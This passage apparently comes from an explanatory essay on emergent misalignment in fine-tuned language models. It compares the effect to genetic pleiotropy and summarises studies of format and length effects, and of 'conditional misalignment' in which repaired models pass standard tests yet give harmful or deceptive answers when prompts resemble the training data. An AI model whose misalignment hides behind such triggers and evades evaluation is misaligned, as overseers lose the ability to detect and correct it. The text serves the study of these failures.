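A behavior that rises from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Similarly, a genetic variant can have a large effect in one genetic background and none in another.

Some of this spread may be due to the method. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may come from reduced ability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, so the training may have barely affected the parts that matter. Each combination of model and data had only one training run.

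Models with the same overall rate also misbehaved in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on Betley's eight standard questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20, and the behavior that differed most was usually deception.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. OpenAI's researchers think that a model learns many personas in pretraining and that bad data strengthens a misaligned one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is ordinary generalization. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, nearer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance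 and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. They grouped the prompts before averaging and reported results from each model's best layer, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. Even so, the norm of reaction here varies with a measurable quantity, the distance from the training data.

They also converted the advice in the training data into code and the code into advice, keeping the content the same. The effect dropped by 52.5 percent on average. A change of persona would not easily explain that drop, unless the format is part of what evokes the persona.

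Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found another superficial influence, the length of the training answers. A misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again.

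Pleiotropy doesn't exactly match what happens in fine-tuning, because a mutation can change a single letter, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights at once. The similarity also doesn't show that weights are more like genomes than brains, since a small brain injury can also change a person's behavior in many settings. But it does mean that developers can't always change one trait without changing others. Animal breeders can often change one trait on its own by selecting combinations of variants that act together on it, and Mitchell and Cheney compare this to changing only the age or the glasses in a generated face.

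Attempts to repair a misaligned model can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt told it to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 25 percent. With the same prompt and only 20 percent insecure code, the rate was still 22.3 percent.

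Another model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control model, which was trained on insecure code for teaching and had seemed aligned. It gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

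In each case, the trained weights already determined the bad answers, but the standard questions did not elicit them. Later training did not reliably remove the problem. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct could pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers to prompts that looked like code.
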